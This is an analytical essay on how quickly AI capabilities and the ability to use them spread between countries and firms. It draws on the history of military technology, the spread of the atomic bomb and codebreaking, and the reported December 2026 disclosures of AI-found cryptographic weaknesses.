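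Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Research did not necessarily go four times faster, because researchers also wait for experiments to run, and the experiments need chips. But a shortage of chips gives an advantage to the developer that already has the most. The leading developer also has the strongest model to do research with, and can use it months before anyone else can rent it. How much a lead matters depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research.

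### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They argue that compute determines what an AI can do much as the amount of fissile material determines a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. Under their plan, sellers would need licenses that record where every high-end chip goes, inspectors would check that the chips were still there, and the chips could shut down if someone moved them to an unauthorized country. Companies would secure dangerous weights against theft and check the identity of customers who wanted to use sensitive abilities. Governments would also agree never to allow the open release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

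The case depends on attackers having the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered virus would spread before anyone could develop a vaccine. Water and power companies often run outdated software that they cannot easily take offline to repair, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite having little expertise, and expect that a similar group with AI help could do far more harm.

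Toner's objection that such controls only cause a delay follows from the access effect. At the rate of algorithmic progress in the two-budget example, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls a hundredfold in about five years. Pilz and colleagues still expect oversight of the largest developers to help with the worst risks "at least for a time", and the leaders could use that time to build defenses.

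Delaying the spread of AI capabilities helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. A leading developer can use its better model to find software flaws before attackers do, but even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one had helped to design. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may have to limit the spread of abilities that strongly favor attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore most persuasive about a narrow set of biological abilities and about the public release of model weights, which nobody can undo.

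### Holding a lead over China

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a US attempt to monopolize superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that China would sabotage such a project before it succeeded, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. They also doubt that any American company could protect its secrets from a superpower. Tightening security that much could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies.

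Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years, he argued, could therefore be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

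He also wanted a lead for safety reasons. With a two-month lead, the United States would race ahead for fear of China and have no time to check whether its AI was under control. With a two-year lead, it could afford to pause for six months at a dangerous moment. Once its victory was clear, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules on safety and proliferation, much as it had offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power.

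Aschenbrenner did not think the United States would keep its lead automatically. He judged that Chinese chips were only two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's, even under American export controls, and that China could build power plants much faster. He expected the American advantage to come from better algorithms, which he thought might soon help as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he believed China could easily steal them, because a spy could explain the essential recipe in an hour's phone call and China already had engineers who knew how to run large training jobs. He proposed locking down the laboratories within 12 to 24 months.

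By the earlier arithmetic, a tenfold algorithmic advantage gives the leader about 11 months over a rival whose spending grows equally fast, but no lead if the rival steals the algorithms. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on the kind of security that Hendrycks and colleagues consider unrealistic. His plan also requires China to wait while the United States pulls ahead, although he predicted that each side would have strong incentives to strike the other's computing clusters first.

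His two-year target now looks distant. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and Interconnects notes that the leading open models now come from China. *How far behind are open models?* gives a longer lag of eight to ten months, using tests with unpublished questions. Adding a seven-month wait before release, like GPT-4's, to the longest of these estimates gives a lead of about 17 months, assuming Chinese developers release their own models immediately.

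## The view that access will spread but the ability to use it will not

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by between four and ten months, so almost any government or large company can download something close to what the leading laboratories were selling earlier in 2026. People who hold the third view accept this but doubt that access is enough. An organization also needs hardware, skilled staff and a willingness to reorganize its work, which they expect to spread slowly or not at all. Their evidence comes mainly from economic history and from armed forces, which have often owned a technology for years before doing anything useful with it.

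### Arriving sooner, used less

Comin and Hobijn, who estimated the 45-year average lag, also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin and Mestieri found that over the past two centuries, poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in how heavily they ended up using each technology widened. In their model of economic growth, these two trends account for about 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. The 80% figure depends on the model, but they observed the two trends in the adoption curves.

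Lack of access can't explain all of these gaps, because some are between rich countries. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe used Comin and Hobijn's dataset to compare the United States with Japan between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers. The United States had nearly twice as many computers per person. Japan was wealthy and made computers itself, so Japanese firms and households could have bought more if they had seen a reason to.

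### Money and reorganization

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain such gaps between armed forces with adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much its armed forces have to change their doctrine, training and promotion. The money needed depends mostly on the price of each unit, and is lower when the technology also has civilian buyers. Horowitz can't observe a military's capacity to change, so he estimates it from things such as how broadly the military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how many years have passed since a lost war or a change of regime disrupted it.

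The table gives his ratings of four innovations, as reported in the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. The outcomes come from another review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Money needed | Change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies built submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead |
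| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Mostly major powers at first, then others as the cost fell |
| Big-gun battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, partly because it had less of an old fleet to abandon |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the older Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it wanted carriers mainly for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and their officers saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield with its own striking power. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, adds that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and that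 China, after two decades of trying, was only starting to become competent in 2018. The hard part is getting the ship, its planes and the rest of the fleet to work together.

So a country can get a technology first and still be hurt by a lag in using it. Something similar happened on land in the mid-nineteenth century, when every country in Europe got railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army worked out how to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly, and the others had to reorganize to catch up.

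The Yale reviewer is skeptical of the theory for three reasons. Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that France doesn't qualify, although it has a carrier that launches planes by catapult. The reasoning also risks being circular, because one can easily infer that a military had the capacity to change from the fact that it changed. And North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world, so a determined government can sometimes make up for a lack of money. These criticisms are fair, and the second is the most damaging. The carrier example still holds, because the Royal Navy's attachment to battleships was visible before anyone knew how carriers would turn out.

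In 2018 Horowitz was unsure how widely the military advantages of AI would spread. Commercial demand had spread railroads so quickly that no country could keep a military advantage from them for long, and AI might go the same way. But if the most capable algorithms took more computing power than most countries could afford, AI would add to the advantages of countries that were already ahead. He thought computing power would matter mainly for training, since a trained algorithm could run on much less.

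For organizations that rent or download a model, reorganizing is now a bigger obstacle than money, which puts AI closest to the bottom row of Horowitz's table. That should worry established powers, because the groups that turned down suicide bombing were older and more successful, and had the most to lose by changing. Horowitz saw signs of the same reluctance in the US military. Project Maven, which used image recognition to sort drone footage, was relatively easy to introduce because it threatened no high-status job. But the Air Force, where fighter pilots dominate, hesitated over uncrewed aircraft, and the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot.

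### Know-how that thieves cannot steal

In Horowitz's account, aircraft carriers were hard to use. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the most advanced weapons have also become much harder to copy. They compare Germany's response to *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made every older battleship obsolete, with China's response to the F-22, the stealth fighter the United States put into service in 2005.

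Germany copied the new type of ship within three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience in building warships. Its navy chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had opposed making battleships more capable because the cost might break up the political coalition behind his fleet, and he had obstructed German research on turbines. When the British and German fleets met at Jutland in 1916, their hit rates were 2.45% and 2.3%.

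China had much more help. A Soviet physicist had published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). China also obtained the American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge it still clearly worse.

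They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each one can interfere with the others. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Engineers learn to deal with such problems through experience, and much of what they learn is never written down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could pass on only a fraction of what they knew.

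Money doesn't buy the experience quickly, either. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that China had invested more than $20 billion in aircraft engines over a decade and that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. A strong civilian industry doesn't help much. Japan led the world in many high-technology industries when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16C, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

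This view has weaknesses. The judgment on the J-20 is now seven years old and relies partly on anonymous Chinese sources, and China has since built the aircraft in large numbers. Schmid's study of patents is also weak evidence against this view. The Gillis' view of drones has held up less well. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that earlier predictions of cheap drones spreading quickly now looked "surreal". Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies were soon using small drones by the million. Few of these were copies of advanced American drones, so the argument about imitation may still be right. But a cheap weapon that was good enough spread anyway, and the same could easily happen with AI.

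Their argument also applies much more to making a model than to running one. A spy who steals a fighter's designs still has to build the plane, but a model's weights are the finished product, and a copy works as well as the original. Even the skill of making models seems to spread more easily than the skill of making jet engines. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put it about five months behind the American public frontier, using a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

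### Electricity and submarines

Ding and Dafoe think military historians have spent too much time on weapons. They think AI is more like electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and brings its full benefits only when people change other things to suit it. American factories had practical dynamos by the 1880s, but electricity did not transform them until the 1920s, after engineers had learned to give each machine its own motor.

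Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology can entrench the lead of the strongest militaries if they also have the strongest civilian industries. An army that wants to use electricity everywhere needs electricians, suppliers and power stations, and most of these belong to the civilian economy. Horowitz and others had suggested instead that commercial technologies spread quickly between armed forces and narrow the gaps between them.

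Military electrification was slow even among the leaders. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Britain fitted wireless sets to its fleet in 1900, but the Royal Navy's radio network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Skilled people were also hard to keep. Shortly before the First World War, a civilian electrician could earn about $100 a month, while the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40.

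Russia is their main example of an army that fell behind. It had some skilled specialists. Japan sent a delegation to learn from Russian experts on electric mines in 1877, and Russian operators jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But Russian electrical engineering depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts, and Russia generated far less electricity per head than Britain. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

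Russia was poorer and generally less developed than Britain, which might explain the whole lag. To test that, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few civilian uses and needed a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its best submarines matched those of other navies. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic during the war, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight there in 1916 and 1917. If poverty or a rigid military culture had been the whole explanation, Russia should have lagged equally in both technologies.

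The comparison is clever but fairly weak evidence. It involves two countries and two technologies, and a poor country can nearly always pay for one small fleet of specialists more easily than for a whole modern industry. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one case has limits. They also seem too confident in arguing that forecasts of AI transforming military power within ten to twenty years severely underestimate the wait. Armed forces in 1900 had to build power systems and wire their ships and forts, whereas most armed forces today already have the computers and networks that AI runs on. Fourth-generation mobile phones spread quickly because they too built on existing infrastructure.

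Ding applied the idea to rivalry between whole economies in a later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to Drezner's (2025) review, Ding argues that a rising power overtakes the leader when its institutions can spread an innovation across most industries, whether or not it dominates the industry the innovation came from. Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading innovations than most accounts imply, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. If he is right, the Chinese origin of the best open-weight models is weak evidence of which country will gain the most from them.

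### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Running a finished AI model can take a lot of hardware, although Horowitz assumed in 2018 that a finished algorithm would need little. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model at its release, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even when each parameter is shrunk to half a byte, a common practice, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and nearly all of that has to fit in the memory of the AI chips for the model to run at a useful speed. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of them, and more to hold the text it is working on. At a full byte per parameter, it needs 35. A high-end gaming chip with 24 gigabytes would hold less than 2% of the model.

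Most individuals can't afford eighteen chips that sold for tens of thousands of dollars each, but a mid-sized company or a university can. This is a low barrier compared with aircraft carriers, and one copy can serve many users. The hardware matters more when an organization wants the model to do a lot of work. Suppose two countries both have Kimi K3. If one can spare 18,000 H100s and the other 1.8 million, the first can run 1,000 copies and the second 100,000. The second country can get a hundred times as much work done with the same weights.

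The anonymous writer scaling01 makes a similar point about a war between the United States and China, where it would matter a great deal whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only slower, older ones. The writer also thinks common measures understate the gap between the two countries because they leave out model size and the compute used to reach an answer. Kimi K3 generally uses more compute than American models to get the same result. If it needed twice as much, a country running it on a tenth as many chips would get a twentieth as much work done.

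Companies can use open-weight models without buying servers, because cloud providers run the models for them and charge by the token. The biggest developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so there is other capacity to rent. Renting works well for an ordinary business, but a government that expects sanctions or war can't rely on a foreign cloud. The number of chips it has at home limits how far it can use AI, whatever its access to weights.

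This limit loosens over time for any fixed level of ability. Smaller models will probably match Kimi K3 before long, and the hardware needed will shrink, as Toner expects. But people who can run last year's model cheaply may want to run this year's, or far more copies. So computing power will probably stay scarce for heavy users, even as it becomes easy to get enough for a single answer.

### AI agents as the missing staff

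None of the technologies in the historical cases could help people use them. A dynamo could not train electricians, and Chinese engineers could not put questions to stolen designs for a stealth aircraft. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, can write software, explain it and fix it when it breaks. If a country or company can use agents in place of the skilled staff it lacks, the slow accumulation of experience that Gilli and Gilli describe and a shortage of trained civilians might both matter much less. Ding and Dafoe themselves name autonomy as one way AI differs from electricity.

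Some evidence suggests that AI could supply some of the skills needed to use it. AI requires specialized skills such as writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. On KernelBench, which tests this skill, scaling01 places Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out five weeks earlier. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 therefore gets help with running it well. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli wrote that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them, though they were judging much weaker systems than today's.

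But armed forces also faced obstacles other than a shortage of skill, and in several cases those mattered more. The American naval officers who resisted radio worried about their own authority. The Royal Navy knew how to build carriers, but its admirals were committed to battleships. An AI agent could have written an excellent plan for either navy, but the same officers would have had to approve it. Agents will probably help least in old organizations whose leaders have the most to lose from change.

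Agents should do much more for a new organization, which has no leaders attached to old ways of working. A small firm can build its work around agents from the first day, and so can a criminal group. The delay between getting access to AI and using it well is therefore a poor defense against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. The delay may also be shorter for a start-up than for a large company with better models and more money.

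Much of what an organization knows is also missing from any model's training data. The Gillis describe an engineer with thirty years in manufacturing who can tell that one design will be easier to make than another but can't say exactly why. Agents can learn some of this by reading a company's files and seeing the results of what they try, if the company lets them and someone can judge those results. The Gillis found that people pass on this kind of knowledge best face to face, which suggests that a company without experienced staff would have trouble even checking an agent's work in a physical trade like shipbuilding. Software is easier to check because an agent can run the program and see whether it works.

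If agents replaced skilled staff, a country that lacked engineers would need chips to run the agents, and it would be competing for those chips with countries that already have more. The advantage would pass from countries with many trained people to countries with a lot of inference compute, and access to open weights would not remove that advantage.

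## How long the atomic bomb and codebreaking methods stayed secret

The argument that AI capabilities will spread quickly assumes that rivals soon learn what the leader knows. The manufacturers Mansfield studied lost their secrets within about a year, but they could only fire or sue employees who talked. The American and British governments could imprison people, and they used that power to protect the atomic bomb and their work on codes. Codebreaking is the better test of how long knowledge alone can stay secret, because a method of breaking codes is almost pure knowledge, while a bomb also requires material that is very hard to make. Codebreaking is also closer to what AI companies reported to the US government in 2026.

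### Who got the bomb, and when

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Nine other states have built one since, including South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Every atomic bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

| State | First test | Years after the US test | Main source of the fissile material |
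|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 | Its own reactor, fueled partly with uranium taken from Germany |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 | Its own reactors, with some plutonium from Canada |
| France | February 1960 | 15 | Its own reactors |
| China | October 1964 | 19 | An enrichment plant begun with Soviet help |
| Israel | No open test; probably had a bomb by 1967 | About 22 | A reactor built by France |
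| India | May 1974 | 29 | A reactor supplied by Canada |
| South Africa | No acknowledged test; first device around 1979 | About 34 | Its own enrichment plant |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 | Enrichment machines based on designs stolen in the Netherlands |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 | A reactor modeled on a published British design |

These dates have the same problems as the ones for computers and stealth aircraft. Pakistan could probably have exploded a bomb ten years earlier than it did, but it waited until India resumed testing. The table also leaves out countries that could have built a bomb and decided against it, such as Sweden, which had a serious program into the 1960s. Politics therefore accounts for much of the long lags in the lower rows.

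Secrecy about how a bomb works explains very little of the time the bomb took to spread. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore hired a few young physicists who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. In less than three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. Libya had better information than those physicists, because it bought drawings of a working bomb from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It also bought parts for enrichment machines from the network, but it never enriched a useful amount of uranium and gave up in 2003.

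### What the Soviet Union learned, and how much it helped

Secrecy mattered more in the 1940s, when nobody outside the American project had built a bomb. The Soviet Union got help from spies, an official American publication, the news that the bomb worked, and captured uranium.

Soviet spies were reporting on the British bomb project by late 1941, and later on the American one. In 1942 the young physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this silence pointed to a bomb program. These warnings led only to a small project, whose main laboratory had about 25 scientists in the spring of 1944. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded the Soviet leadership in a way that nearly four years of secret reports had not, and two weeks later, on August 20, 1945, Stalin gave the project almost unlimited resources.

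The demonstration also helped scientists. When the British told a group of captured German physicists about Hiroshima, several refused to believe it. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of the group, had thought a bomb would need far more uranium than it does. Within about a week, with no new data except the knowledge that somebody had succeeded, he gave the others a roughly correct account of how the bomb worked.

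The best information from spies came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at the same laboratory, passed on similar material without knowing about Fuchs, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. Soviet designers already had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but copying was safer. Historians' estimates of the time espionage saved range from about one year to three.

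The US government released its official account, the Smyth Report by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It explained the general physics and described which ways of producing fissile material had worked, but left out how to set the bomb off. The Soviet Union printed about 30,000 copies in Russian in early 1946. Only a handful of people in the Soviet project could see what the spies sent, but any engineer could read the report. It probably saved little time for the project's leaders, who already knew most of it. It was more useful to the thousands who had to build the plants.

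Even with this information, the Soviets needed uranium. They started their first experimental reactor in December 1946 and tested their first bomb 32 months later, each about four years after the Americans. The Americans had taken 31 months between the same two steps. A detailed description of the finished bomb did not make the Soviets faster than the Americans over this period, although they might have been slower without it. Most of the time went into building a large reactor and making enough plutonium in it. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, reportedly estimated that about 100 tons of uranium compounds from Germany had saved a year.

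Some American officials overestimated how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, expected them to take up to 20 years, partly because he had tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore and thought they had little of their own. They mined huge quantities of poor ore instead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, had guessed three or four years in 1944, because they thought any country with good scientists could catch up. In July 1948 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, four years after the Soviets actually tested their first bomb in 1949.

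Britain didn't need spies, because its scientists had worked inside the American project. Congress cut off cooperation in 1946, Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, and it succeeded in 1952. Despite its excellent information, Britain had little money and finished three years after the Soviet Union, which had stolen its information and gave the bomb priority over almost everything else. Without spies or German uranium, the Soviet Union might have lagged the United States by six to eight years. This rough estimate adds the time saved by each to the actual lag, and the two probably overlap.

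Knowledge became a tighter constraint with the hydrogen bomb, because the states that wanted one already had fissile material and experienced designers. China tested its first hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb, while France took eight and a half years. French designers spent much of that time on ideas that didn't work. By their own later accounts, a senior British official confirmed to them in 1967 which idea was right. They tested a bomb about a year later. A single hint can therefore save years, but only for a group that already has everything else it needs.

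### Three discoveries in cryptography

In cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, anyone with the right idea can check it with a pencil or an ordinary computer. They don't need a scarce material like plutonium.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. Public-key cryptography gives each person one key to publish and another to keep private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

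James Ellis, at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he couldn't find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, soon after joining the agency, and recalled that it took him about half an hour once someone had described the problem. Around 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, worked out a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. The agency saw no good way to use these methods on the computers of the time.

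According to IEEE-USA InSight, Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle independently invented public-key cryptography in 1976, and the British government kept its own version secret until 1997. Diffie and Hellman published the general idea and the method for agreeing on a key. In 1977 three researchers at MIT developed RSA, which is essentially Cocks's system and which the internet still uses. GCHQ was therefore six years ahead on the idea, four on a working cipher and about two on agreeing on keys. The British government kept its work secret for 27 years, but for most of that time the only thing still hidden was that GCHQ had been first.

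GCHQ's lead was short partly because the hard step was asking whether people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Diffie and Hellman cared about this because they expected ordinary people and businesses to communicate by computer, a need that a government agency with couriers didn't have. By 2010, the civilian version supported trade worth over $1 trillion a year, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

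The second discovery stayed secret for much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's designers learned to test it with a technique now called differential cryptanalysis, in which the analyst encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that turn up more often than they should can be used to learn about the key.

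The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) knew of a codebreaking technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, already knew it and wanted IBM to keep quiet, because it worked against many other ciphers. Outsiders suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in DES. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the technique and found that DES resisted it unusually well, and that small changes to the design made DES much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known. The technique stayed secret for at least 16 years, and nobody has published when the NSA first had it.

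Linear cryptanalysis uses simple relations between the bits of a message, its coded version and the key that hold slightly more often than chance would allow. With a very large number of messages, an attacker can use this small bias to work out part of the key. Mitsuru Matsui, of Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, published such an attack on DES in 1993 and used it to recover a key a year later. DES is much weaker against linear cryptanalysis than against differential cryptanalysis. Its designers took great care to protect it against the differential method, so they probably didn't know about the linear one. This evidence is indirect, because the NSA might have known about the weakness and left it in place, or found the method in the 1980s and kept it secret.

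These lags seem to depend mostly on how many people outside the agencies were working on the same problems. In 1974 hardly anyone in universities studied how to break modern ciphers, and the field didn't hold its first regular conference until 1981. By the 1990s the field was large. When the NSA declassified its Skipjack cipher in 1998, academics took only months to find an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the message. By then an agency probably could no longer count on a 16-year lead, as it could in the 1970s.

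Known lags in cryptography are heavily biased toward cases that somebody eventually disclosed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes on record in any detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. The agency may hold methods that nobody has rediscovered in 50 years. The three cases show that outsiders can catch up, but not how often they fail to.

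### The disclosures of December 2026

For two weeks in late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI model had broken the encryption that protects the internet. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new "post-quantum" codes, which should withstand quantum computers that could one day break today's public-key systems. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude produced the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based codes. A panel of cryptographers calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is much larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

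These public papers are unrelated to the secret findings that came to light two days later. On December 2 the NSA (2026) told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum codes immediately. It said leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but it did not identify the companies or the codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement the NSA issued the same day with two other federal cybersecurity offices, which said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that backed the NSA's call, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

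On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working independently, had in recent months discovered flaws in some widely used internet codes while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the codes. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

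The companies didn't say which codes are affected, but Soghoian collects several guesses. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that researchers had broken P-256, a standard that much of the internet uses to agree on keys and sign data, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" much more loosely than most people do. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, came to suspect something similar by studying which codes the NSA had told operators to remove. Nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed either account. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe any of the listed codes as weakened, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway.

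### How long the new secret might last

Two companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other. After the first discoveries in the 1970s, the second came two to six years later for public-key cryptography and at least 16 years later for differential cryptanalysis. The gap was probably shorter this time because both companies' models became good enough at mathematics at about the same time. If so, a weakness like this will stay secret until another developer applies an equally good model to the same problem.

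The coincidence on its own is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a laboratory with a good enough model has the same chance of finding the weakness in every month it looks, and takes *T* months on average. Once the first laboratory has succeeded, the second needs another *T* months on average. If the second discovery came three months after the first (an invented figure, since the companies withheld the dates), the best estimate of *T* is three months, and a third laboratory with an equally good model would also need about three months. But a three-month gap is compatible, at the usual 90% level, with an average wait of anything from one month to almost five years. It is also unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weakness.

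The lag of four to ten months between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is better evidence. The models that found the weaknesses had not been released, which could add more than half a year to the lag, as it did with GPT-4. These figures suggest that an outside developer would have a comparable model between a few months and about a year and a half after the original discovery, and some of that time has already passed. A developer that keeps its best model private, as the American ones do, could get there sooner without anyone knowing. Repeating the discovery could also take longer than this if it required a lot of inference compute or help from expert cryptographers, since the weights provide neither.

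The announcements probably shortened the time others needed to rediscover the methods. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible, and the Smyth Report described which methods had worked. Since December 2, every capable laboratory has known that there is something to find in today's cryptography, and the NSA's list of codes to remove shows where to start. The agencies had little choice, since they couldn't ask thousands of organizations to replace their codes urgently without giving a reason. Rediscovery is also easier here than with the bomb, because the codes are public standards that anyone can study.

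Anthropic and OpenAI seem to expect the secret to be short-lived. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum codes several years from now, but have moved that up to the first half of 2027. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. The federal government is on a much slower schedule. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June 2026 gives agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the civilian standards, has said it will soon publish a faster timeline for retiring the old codes.

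If the secret lasts about a year, Toner's adaptation buffer will be long enough for companies that can replace their software in months but much too short for most others. Some equipment can't be updated at all, because its codes are built into the hardware. By contrast, Martin reports that one of the post-quantum standards already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. However long the secret lasts, it won't protect messages that an enemy recorded years ago. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting coded traffic to read later.

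The harm from a leak would depend on how expensive the weaknesses are to exploit, which outsiders don't know. An attack that needs a warehouse of chips for a month would matter greatly to governments but be nearly irrelevant to ordinary criminals. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official whom Soghoian cites, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings and that moving to new codes is a strategic priority, not an emergency. Officials have also been trying to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

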